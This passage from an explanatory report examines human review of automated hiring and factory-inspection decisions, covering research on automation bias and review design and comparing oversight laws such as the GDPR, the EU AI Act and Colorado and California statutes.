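Neither experiment included a group in which software alone made the hiring decision, so they can't show whether a human decision improves or worsens the result. They do support dividing the work. Software may be better for asking every applicant the same questions, even if a person is better for weighing the answers.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

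A useless check can also do harm by persuading people to accept a system they would otherwise refuse. The legal scholar Ben Green makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee software used by governments. He concluded that most research contradicts the documents' assumption that people can do this reliably.

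This leads to Green's second objection. An agency that worries about a system's errors should repair it or stop using it, but the promise of a human reviewer lets the agency keep using it as it is. Green argues that if officials trust a system so little that they want people to override it regularly, a reviewer who overrides badly won't solve the problem.

Green illustrates this with a 2016 decision by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, at sentencing. The court required a written list of warnings about the program and relied on the judges' discretion. It also upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that there is no reason to use a program that may only support a decision the judge would have reached anyway.

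Some official guidance makes decisions worse by treating frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the reviewer isn't really checking. If a system is right 98% of the time, a good reviewer should usually agree with it. A recruiter who has to reject one in ten of its recommendations to look independent would mostly be overturning correct ones.

*The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Berkman Klein Center, 2021) quotes an opinion piece in which Green extends his warning from governments to companies. An employer may buy a doubtful CV-screening tool because a recruiter will confirm each rejection. A factory may keep a camera that misses cracks because an inspector checks the parts at the end of the line. In both cases, having a reviewer removes the pressure to fix the software, whether or not the review works.

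The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the person nearest a machine can become a "moral crumple zone" when something goes wrong. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish drew on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where operators took much of the blame for failures in systems they only partly controlled.

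A recruiter who has two days to confirm 360 rejections can be blamed for decisions they had little time to check. The vendor can say that its customers make the decisions, as Workday does, and the employer can say that a recruiter approved each one. At Texas City, it would have been easy to blame the operators who overfilled the tower and overlook the managers who had put off repairing its level transmitter.

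Fear of blame can also distort the checking. Recruiters have to defend advancing someone the software rejected, but can justify a rejection by pointing to the score, so they are unlikely to correct a wrong one. An inspector may scrap every doubtful part because nobody gets into trouble for wasting a good one, and this raises *f*.

Green's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion, because poor results in most studies don't show that a particular reviewer will fail. The Siemens workers with heat maps did better than very accurate software, and Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their software's errors. His remedy allows for such cases. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval. A private employer has no public to ask, but it could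 still require such evidence before it relies on a reviewer.

### What a person may know that the software doesn't

The best argument for human review on grounds of accuracy is that a reviewer may know a relevant fact that isn't in the software's data, such as the reason for a career gap or a change of wood supplier. The reviewer can then use that fact to correct the software's prediction, instead of trying to make a better prediction from the same data.

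Hoffman and colleagues' results weaken this reply but don't refute it. Their managers had interviewed the applicants, so they had information the test lacked, but those who overruled it most still did worse. Extra information isn't enough if people also act on irrelevant impressions. An employer could ask the reviewer to name the fact that justifies an override, or could limit the number of overrides so that managers save them for the clearest cases. The employer could also collect the reviewer's judgement separately and use a formula to combine it with the software's. Berger and colleagues note that researchers have often found gains from combining independent human and AI judgements in this way.

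### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Other reasons for human review would hold even if people made at least as many mistakes as the software. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies two such reasons, accountability and empathy, in addition to the correction of errors and bias.

An employer has legal duties to applicants and workers whether or not a person reviews its software's decisions. Adding a reviewer who lacks the time or authority to change anything creates a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. The argument from accountability is that a person must answer for software's decisions because software can't compensate anyone and isn't deterred by punishment. This argument applies less to the reviewer than to the manager who chose the system, set the cut-off score and decided how many cases each reviewer would handle.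 In a factory, it also applies to whoever decides that a plant may start with a known fault.

Empathy means understanding someone's circumstances and responding to them. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student has an undiagnosed disability or is caring for siblings, and adjusts the assessment. A recruiter can make the same allowance for an applicant who left work to look after a parent. But people don't sympathise with everyone equally. Hoffman and colleagues mention a study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure interests were among the most important influences on hiring. A recruiter may feel just as humane making an exception for a fellow rower as for a carer.

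Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. It differs from routine review because the applicant supplies the missing evidence. Jill Hughes, for example, could have told an employer that she did meet the requirement it cited when rejecting her. A reviewer who sees only contested decisions also has fewer chances to overturn correct ones. But Green objects that a right to challenge decisions puts the burden on people already harmed by them, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. Contestability can therefore supplement other checks on hiring software but can't replace them.

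In production, the reasons for a human check other than accuracy apply mainly to decisions that expose people to danger. Workers then need someone with the authority to hear their objection before the machine starts. Judging a bottle or circuit board calls for little empathy, and the decision affects no one who would need to appeal it, though the next workstation or a customer can send the item back.

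### When everyone uses the same system

A check can also protect people from errors that many employers share. Suppose a suitable candidate applies to ten employers, and each employer's screen has a 30% chance of rejecting her. The chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million if the screens err independently, but 30% if they all use the same software with the same settings.

Now suppose each employer has a reviewer who rescues 30% of wrongly rejected applicants, and that the reviewers judge independently. The chance that every employer turns her down falls from 30% to

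0.3 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.8%.

These reviewers could still lower each employer's average accuracy by advancing unsuitable people. An employer looking only at its own results might sensibly remove its reviewer. If all ten did so, the applicant would again have a 30% chance of being excluded by all ten, and no employer would see this in its own figures.

The benefit of having several reviewers depends on them thinking for themselves. If they copy the software's preferences, as participants did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, ten reviewers add almost nothing. Employers could get some of the same protection by using different software or by advancing a few rejected applicants at random, without the risk that all their reviewers distrust applicants with career gaps.

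By the same reasoning, a factory can gain more from adding a mediocre inspector than a second excellent camera. Suppose a camera misses 10% of defects. An identical camera running the same software may miss nearly all of the same ones, so the pair would still miss almost 10%. If the factory instead added an inspector who misses 20% of defects, but for unrelated reasons, only 2% would go undetected. As with two inspectors, that figure would be higher if the camera and the inspector tended to miss the same defects.

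## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Few laws require a person to check every automated decision. Most either define what a check must include for an employer to claim that a person made the decision, or let the affected person ask for a check afterwards. The duties fall almost entirely on employers and software suppliers, so if a reviewer has too little time or information, the employer is usually the one breaking the law.

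Most of these laws concern decisions about people, and none discussed here requires a factory to recheck a bottle or circuit board that a camera has sorted. In production, safety law covers machines that could hurt someone, and employment and data protection law cover software that rates, schedules or disciplines workers.

### Who is protected, and when a person must act

The table compares the main rules on decisions about people as of late 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's data protection law. The AI Act is the EU's law on AI systems, and most of its duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk.

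| Rule | Applicants | Employees | When a person must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Before a significant decision, or on request where an exception allows automation | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | While the system is in use | 2 December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Yes | On request, after an automated decision | February 2026 |
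| Italy, Decree 179, Article 41 | Final hiring decision only | Yes | Before the final decision | 23 October 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Yes | No general duty, but human involvement takes a tool outside the rules | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | No | Discipline and dismissal | Before the decision | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes | Yes | On request, after an adverse decision | 1 January 2027 |
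| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | Promotion only | Never | January 2023 |

The AI Act covers the most stages of recruitment. Its list of high-risk uses, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), includes placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes advertising, so an employer there can let software choose who sees a job advert without having to offer anyone a review under that law.

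The AI Act's duties for recruitment systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Italy acted sooner, with Article 41 of Legislative Decree 179, which requires a person to make the final decision when an employer uses AI to hire or dismiss someone, change their employment, discipline them or assess their performance. But according to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), searching for and selecting candidates doesn't count as a final decision, even when it eliminates someone. Dagnino, in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro* ("New rules for AI and work"), traces this exemption to requests made while parliament was reviewing the draft. If software rejects 360 of 400 applicants and a manager chooses among the other 40, the decree requires human judgement only for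 the manager's choice, although the GDPR still protects the 360 who were rejected.

California's SB 947 covers employees only when their employer disciplines or dismisses them, and it does not cover job applicants, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and offers its own protection from management by algorithm.

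One reason to protect employees first is that losing a job usually does more harm than not getting one. Another is that employers dismiss far fewer people than they reject, so checking every dismissal takes less work than checking every rejection. But laws that cover only employees leave out applicants, and mistakes in applicants' cases are the least likely to be discovered. A dismissed worker at least knows what happened and has colleagues who can speak about the work.

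### Understanding the output

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. Colorado's law is more specific about what a reviewer needs to know for "meaningful human review": the output's intended use, its important limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The supplier doesn't have to reveal its source code or the model's internal weights.

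A recruiter who sees a score of 34 might learn that the software compares work experience and qualifications with the job advert, and that it handles foreign qualifications badly. That would be enough to justify a closer look at an applicant trained abroad, but it wouldn't necessarily explain why this applicant scored 34 and not 60.

Punzi and colleagues examined recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose language model. The software's supplier is responsible for meeting the AI Act's requirements, but it depends on the model's developer for much of the technical information. If the supplier lacks that information, it can't pass it on to the employer, and a recruiter may struggle to oversee the software.

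Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain why the Act names no other bias. Too little trust in software can also spoil a review, but the Act doesn't mention this problem.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the law for placing the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much people rely on software. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should interpret this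 article as requiring employers to address the bias too.

They also worry that suppliers will think it is enough to notify reviewers that automation bias exists. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The hiring experiments described earlier suggest that such a notice may make reviewers check more but may not stop them from following a biased tool.

A breach would be hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision doesn't show that a reviewer relied too much on the software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions.

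An expert may also need to know what the right decision would have been. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a supplier tests fairness with the four-fifths rule. Suppose the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.75, just below the threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. The supplier's threshold doesn't bind the reviewer, who has to consider discrimination law. Two careful reviewers could disagree about this case without either being biased towards the software.

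Naming only one bias may also give suppliers a reason to make their software's output look doubtful, since they don't bear the consequences of unnecessary overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. The requirements could then change as the evidence improves, but employers would find it harder to know in advance whether they were complying.

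### Seeing the evidence

A reviewer who sees only a score can't find out whether it is wrong. Colorado's law therefore requires the reviewer to consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For a job application, that would normally mean the CV and the applicant's answers. European data protection authorities similarly said in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

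California's privacy regulations set a three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer that gives recruiters full authority but hides the CVs from them would fail the second part.

Colorado's law has a gap for software that selects the evidence a reviewer sees. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, provided they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A summary that omits an applicant's licence can lead to a rejection just as a low score can, but the employer could argue that the law doesn't apply.

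SB 947 has a different weakness, which is that the human reviewer can corroborate a decision with the same data that the software used. The law requires this review when an employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone. The reviewer can also use other evidence, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.

Suppose software recommends dismissing a machine operator whose station made 15% fewer parts than the others. A reviewer who checks the production log will find the same 15%, because the software got its figure from there. The maintenance records might show that the machine kept jamming, but SB 947 doesn't clearly require the reviewer to look at them. Checking the original data catches calculation errors but not misleading measurements, such as the level reading at Texas City.

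Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers of self-driving factory and warehouse vehicles must give the person supervising a vehicle a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement. The vehicle must alert the supervisor to dangers that call for intervention, and it must not be able to run autonomously while the supervisory function is off. Recruiters have no comparable protection, since most hiring software will keep producing scores even if nobody can see the applications.

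### Having the power to change the decision

Under the AI Act, a reviewer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, or decide not to use the system at all. The reviewer must also be able to stop the system safely. Italy's decree requires the final decision-maker to have "effective and autonomous decision-making powers", in the words of National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. Ugo Ettore Di Stefano, an Italian employment lawyer quoted in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), expects employers to have to prove that there is a real process behind the reviewer's signature.

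Giving the reviewer authority on paper may not be enough to satisfy the law. The leading European case is the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a person a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept secret how it weighted different factors. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

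Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no remedy, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

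This reasoning fits hiring software well. A supplier may score applicants, and an employer may reject nearly everyone below a certain score. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, such a rejection can be an automated decision even if a recruiter has real power to change it, because the test is how far the score determined the result. An employer could therefore satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still break the GDPR. However, the judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, so courts will have to decide how closely it applies when an employer runs the software itself.

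Since February 2026, British statute has defined a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The same reform relaxed the rules on automation, so employers can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Most decisions that get only a formal human check are therefore no longer unlawful for that reason, but the employer must still provide these safeguards.

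In one respect, SB 947 gives reviewers more power than the other laws do. If the reviewer can't corroborate the software's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee. An unsure reviewer can usually let the software's decision stand, but under SB 947 a reviewer who does the job honestly has to find support for the decision before it can take effect. This duty applies only when the employer "primarily relies" on the software, a phrase the law doesn't define, as National Law Review points out.

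In a factory, the most important power a person has is often the ability to stop the machine. The Machinery Regulation generally requires machines to have an emergency stop, except where one wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't stop the machine any sooner. Manufacturers must then make the machine safe by other means. For machines whose control software can change its own behaviour, people must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

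The federal standard on process safety sets a comparable rule for American chemical plants. A plant's written procedures must specify when operators should make an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. The standard already applied to Texas City in 2005, where the operators had the power to shut down the unit but didn't know in time that they needed to.

### Answering to the person affected

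When the GDPR allows an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a decision's main elements and the role a high-risk system played in it.

Colorado law sets out the steps in more detail. An employer must tell people before using software that will materially influence a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the employer has 30 days to describe it and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can add a missing licence but can't demand a higher score. The employer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable",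 which employers could use as an excuse to refuse reviews when thousands of people ask.

Italian employees can get an explanation from a person, including how far AI influenced the decision. Di Stefano considers it unclear whether this right extends to people who don't yet have a job. In California, an employer that relied primarily on software to dismiss someone must say so in a separate written notice and give the contact details of a person who can provide more information.

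The remedies differ more than the rights do. In Italy, a dismissal without the required human decision is void. A separate decree from September 2026 also created a criminal offence connected with failing to adopt human oversight measures for high-risk AI, according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026). SB 947 carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. An analysis in National Law Review criticizes the law because employees can't use it to recover lost wages. They may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf. If properly corroborating a dismissal takes an hour of a manager's time, at $60, the $500 penalty alone would deter an employer only if the chance of paying it were above 12%.

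SB 947 makes violations easier to prove. Once someone shows that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new rules on notice and review, and employers usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

Applicants in Colorado can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws. Courts must then divide the fault between the software's developer and the employer, an issue still undecided in *Mobley v. Workday*. The new law also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so an employer can't avoid responsibility by getting the developer to promise that the software is fair.

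Production workers may need protection before any individual decision goes wrong. Article 42 of Italy's Decree 179 requires employers to include AI in their safety risk assessments if it affects production rates, the organisation of work or safety decisions. A union leader quoted in Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026) gives examples such as software that shortens breaks or constantly reschedules shifts. The assessment can cover fatigue and stress that no single scheduling decision would reveal. Employers must also train workers in the specific risks.

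### When the employer says that a person decided

Some laws apply only if software makes the decision or heavily influences it, which gives employers an incentive to claim that a person decided. New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example. It requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. It doesn't require anyone to review the decisions.

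The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a score only if it is the sole factor, carries more weight than any other, or overrules a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer can say that its recruiters weigh the score equally with experience and education, and conclude that it needs no audit. If recruiters in practice reject everyone with a low score, the claim is false, but an outsider can't tell from the employer's website.

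Few employers publish audits. Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs aren't covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

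A similar problem could arise under the AI Act, which lets suppliers decide that some recruitment software isn't high-risk because it plays only a limited part in a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that software meant only to support a decision can determine it if people rely on it too much. The problem is smaller for CV scoring, because the Act always treats recruitment software as high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics.

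In the United States, laws differ in how much a tool must influence a decision before they apply. According to a comparison in National Law Review, California's privacy regulations cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. Colorado's law covers tools that materially influence a decision, and Connecticut's covers those that are a "substantial factor" in one. California's civil rights regulations cover even tools that only facilitate a decision. An employer that adds a human reviewer may therefore avoid one of these laws but remain subject to the others.

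A low threshold seems to fit the experimental findings better. A law that exempts software whenever a person decides would exempt even the biased recommendations that people copied almost exactly in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Green's warning that a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable is especially relevant here, because appointing a reviewer may also remove the audit that would have exposed the bias.

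### Approving 300 rejections in an hour

Suppose hiring software recommends rejecting 300 applicants. For each one, a recruiter sees a name, a score and a one-line reason, with a link to the CV. The recruiter has taken a course on the software and can change any decision, but confirms all 300 rejections in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, without opening a CV. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took about 20 seconds per application without AI, and they were judging a single skill from a short application.

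These rejections are probably automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The recruiter had authority but didn't consider the relevant data, and a "token gesture" doesn't count as human involvement under the 2018 guidelines. The rejections would then be unlawful unless an exception applied. The guidelines suggest that automatic sifting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications. That would be hard to argue for 300 applications, which would take ten hours to read at two minutes per CV.

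The recruiter can interpret the scores and change the decisions but hasn't analysed the other relevant information, so California's privacy regulations treat the software as having substantially replaced a human decision. This doesn't make the rejections unlawful, but an employer large enough for the regulations to apply must give notice before using the software and explain on request how it used it. It must also let applicants opt out, unless it either offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision or qualifies for an exception for hiring tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

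**Colorado's SB 26-189** didn't require the employer to review the rejections before sending them, so the recruiter's speed doesn't break this law. But the software's scores materially influenced the decisions, so the employer owes all 300 applicants an explanation within 30 days. Anyone who then asks for a review is entitled to more than the recruiter's first look, because the reviewer must consider primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". Twenty reviews of 15 minutes each would take five hours.

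The same hour of work could therefore be unlawful in Germany, trigger extra duties in California and make almost no difference in Colorado. No court has set a minimum time per application, and a recruiter could properly reject some people in 12 seconds, such as those without a compulsory licence. The records would still be damaging for the employer because they show that nobody opened a CV. If one in twelve of the rejected applicants was suitable, as in the earlier example, the recruiter turned away about 25 suitable people. An employer could improve its records by adding a two-minute wait before each confirmation, but the recruiter might spend that time answering email instead of reviewing the application.

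## How should a single review be set up?

A recruiter who has to wait two minutes before confirming each rejection has time to read the CV but no particular reason to. Whether they read it depends partly on what they see first and what they must enter before continuing. Many systems show the software's answer first and offer two buttons. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials can confirm or modify its estimate, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend.

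Researchers have tested several other arrangements, mostly on tasks such as reading X-rays or checking facts. Few of the experiments involved hiring, and the best evidence from a factory is still the Siemens experiment with heat maps.

### Judging before seeing the output

People tend to start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who decides before seeing the software's output cannot anchor on it.

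Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half gave their own judgement before seeing an AI's estimate, and the others confirmed or modified the estimate before giving their own judgement. The estimate was right in two cases and wrong in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the estimate first.

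Most of this advantage disappeared when the first group saw the estimate too. When they were asked to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Few accepted the wrong estimate outright (10 of 74), but 32 chose "medium". Those who judged first also didn't have the AI's help on the other two cases, where it was right. Only 35.1% of them got both right unaided, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen the estimates.

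Experts behaved differently in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start and reported 71% of the flagged findings. The other eight had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing them, and reported 65%. These eight then revised only 70 of their 10,560 assessments, including about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI.

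The order made little difference to accuracy. Radiologists were 91% accurate when they saw the flags from the start and 90% accurate when they made a diagnosis first. The AI alone scored 94%. Judging first took no longer on average (both groups spent about 190 seconds per X-ray), although with so few radiologists the experiment could have missed a real slowdown. But those who judged first found the AI less useful.

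Judging before seeing the AI's suggestion probably matters more when reviewers are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made visual estimates alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In their final estimates, their own initial figure had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

A reviewer should also be able to answer "unsure" before seeing the output. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to just 7%.

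### Letting someone else settle disagreements

These experiments suggest that people are poor at combining their own judgement with the software's, since the Spanish participants gave up right answers and the radiologists kept wrong ones. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose removing this step from the reviewer's job. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice.

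The researchers tested the idea by recombining existing human judgements from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had seen the advice. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

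If *h* is a person's accuracy, *a* is the AI's, and their errors are unrelated, the combined accuracy is

h·a + h²·(1 − a) + (1 − h)·a·h.

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters were right 72% of the time unaided and 74% of the time with the better of the two imperfect tools, which was right 85% of the time on its own. The formula gives 86%, only one point better than the tool alone. That estimate is probably optimistic, because two recruiters reading the same application will often make the same mistake. A second recruiter would also have to read about 35% of the applications. In the ten datasets, this share ranged from 22% to 49%.

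### Making people stop and think

Judging first is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about the case. Doctors use others, such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions online with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals.

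Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had a forcing measure, which required them to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
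| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must also have led people to reject some good suggestions. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

The three measures worked about equally well, so there is little reason to make reviewers wait instead of giving them a button. Participants found the system more complex with a forcing measure (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Those who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its suggestion was wrong. If an employer lets reviewers choose the screen they find most pleasant, they may therefore choose the one on which they check suggestions least.

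On a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement ingredient, forcing clearly helped only those who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. The rate for the others rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. None of the three forcing measures tested made them less biased by the recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can lower performance. An employer should therefore test a forcing measure on its own reviewers before relying on it.

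### Evidence instead of a verdict

Software can help a reviewer find the relevant facts without telling them what to conclude. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people checking whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence figure. Nine groups saw different parts of this output, and a tenth got no help.

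The table shows how often people were right about 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant's own verdict was right for 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Worse than with no help |
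| The same, with a confidence figure added | 84% | Worse than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The quotations were the only aid that helped people when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning with a verdict helped more when the assistant was right but led people to over-rely on it when it was wrong, even though every group that received help had read warnings that the information could be misleading. A verdict with only a confidence figure also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone had no statistically clear harmful effect.

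The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them, and the fullest display made them less accurate than they were with no help. A screen that helps new recruiters may therefore make them less accurate a few months later.

Evidence chosen by software can also be incomplete. A program that has overlooked an applicant's licence won't quote it, so the recruiter needs the whole CV. People in the fact-checking experiment could similarly do their own research online.

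*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that most systems explain only their own recommendation and offer nothing useful about the alternatives. A recruiter who learns why an applicant scored 34 still doesn't know what counts in the applicant's favour. The objection is reasonable, but presenting both sides may not solve the problem, since showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

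### When an explanation helps

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. People seem to take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without checking whether the explanation is sound.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) suggests why explanations sometimes help anyway. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A recruiter can check "No forklift licence found" in seconds if it comes with a link to the applicant's qualifications. Checking "Weaker overall profile than other applicants" would take hours, because the recruiter would have to read the other applications.

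Dell'Acqua's model of a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking shows how much a good explanation could reduce errors by making checks easier. When the machine is right 75% of the time and the effort of a check is set at 0.2, the reviewer checks 60% of candidates and gets 4% of all decisions wrong. If the explanation halves that effort to 0.1, the reviewer checks 80% and the error rate falls to 1%. The model assumes that checking always reveals the right decision, so the real gain would be smaller.

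In the closest test in hiring, explanations didn't offset the harm done by wrong AI advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports five online experiments in which people compared two-page CVs with a list of criteria for a head of quality management at a car-industry company. Perhaps the explanations didn't save much work, since participants still had to compare the CV with the criteria to know whether the advice was right.

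Results from other expert tasks are mixed. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasons combined with highlighted text modestly improved decisions about tutoring, but in most conditions people using the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues found that explanations helped expert dermatologists no more than plain AI advice did. The Siemens heat maps worked much better, probably because they made checking quick.

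### What a confidence figure can add

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so 80 of every 100 outputs with 80% confidence are correct. A CV score of 34 often measures similarity to the job advert and isn't a probability. To turn it into one, an employer would have to know how applicants with that score would perform in the job, including those it rejected.

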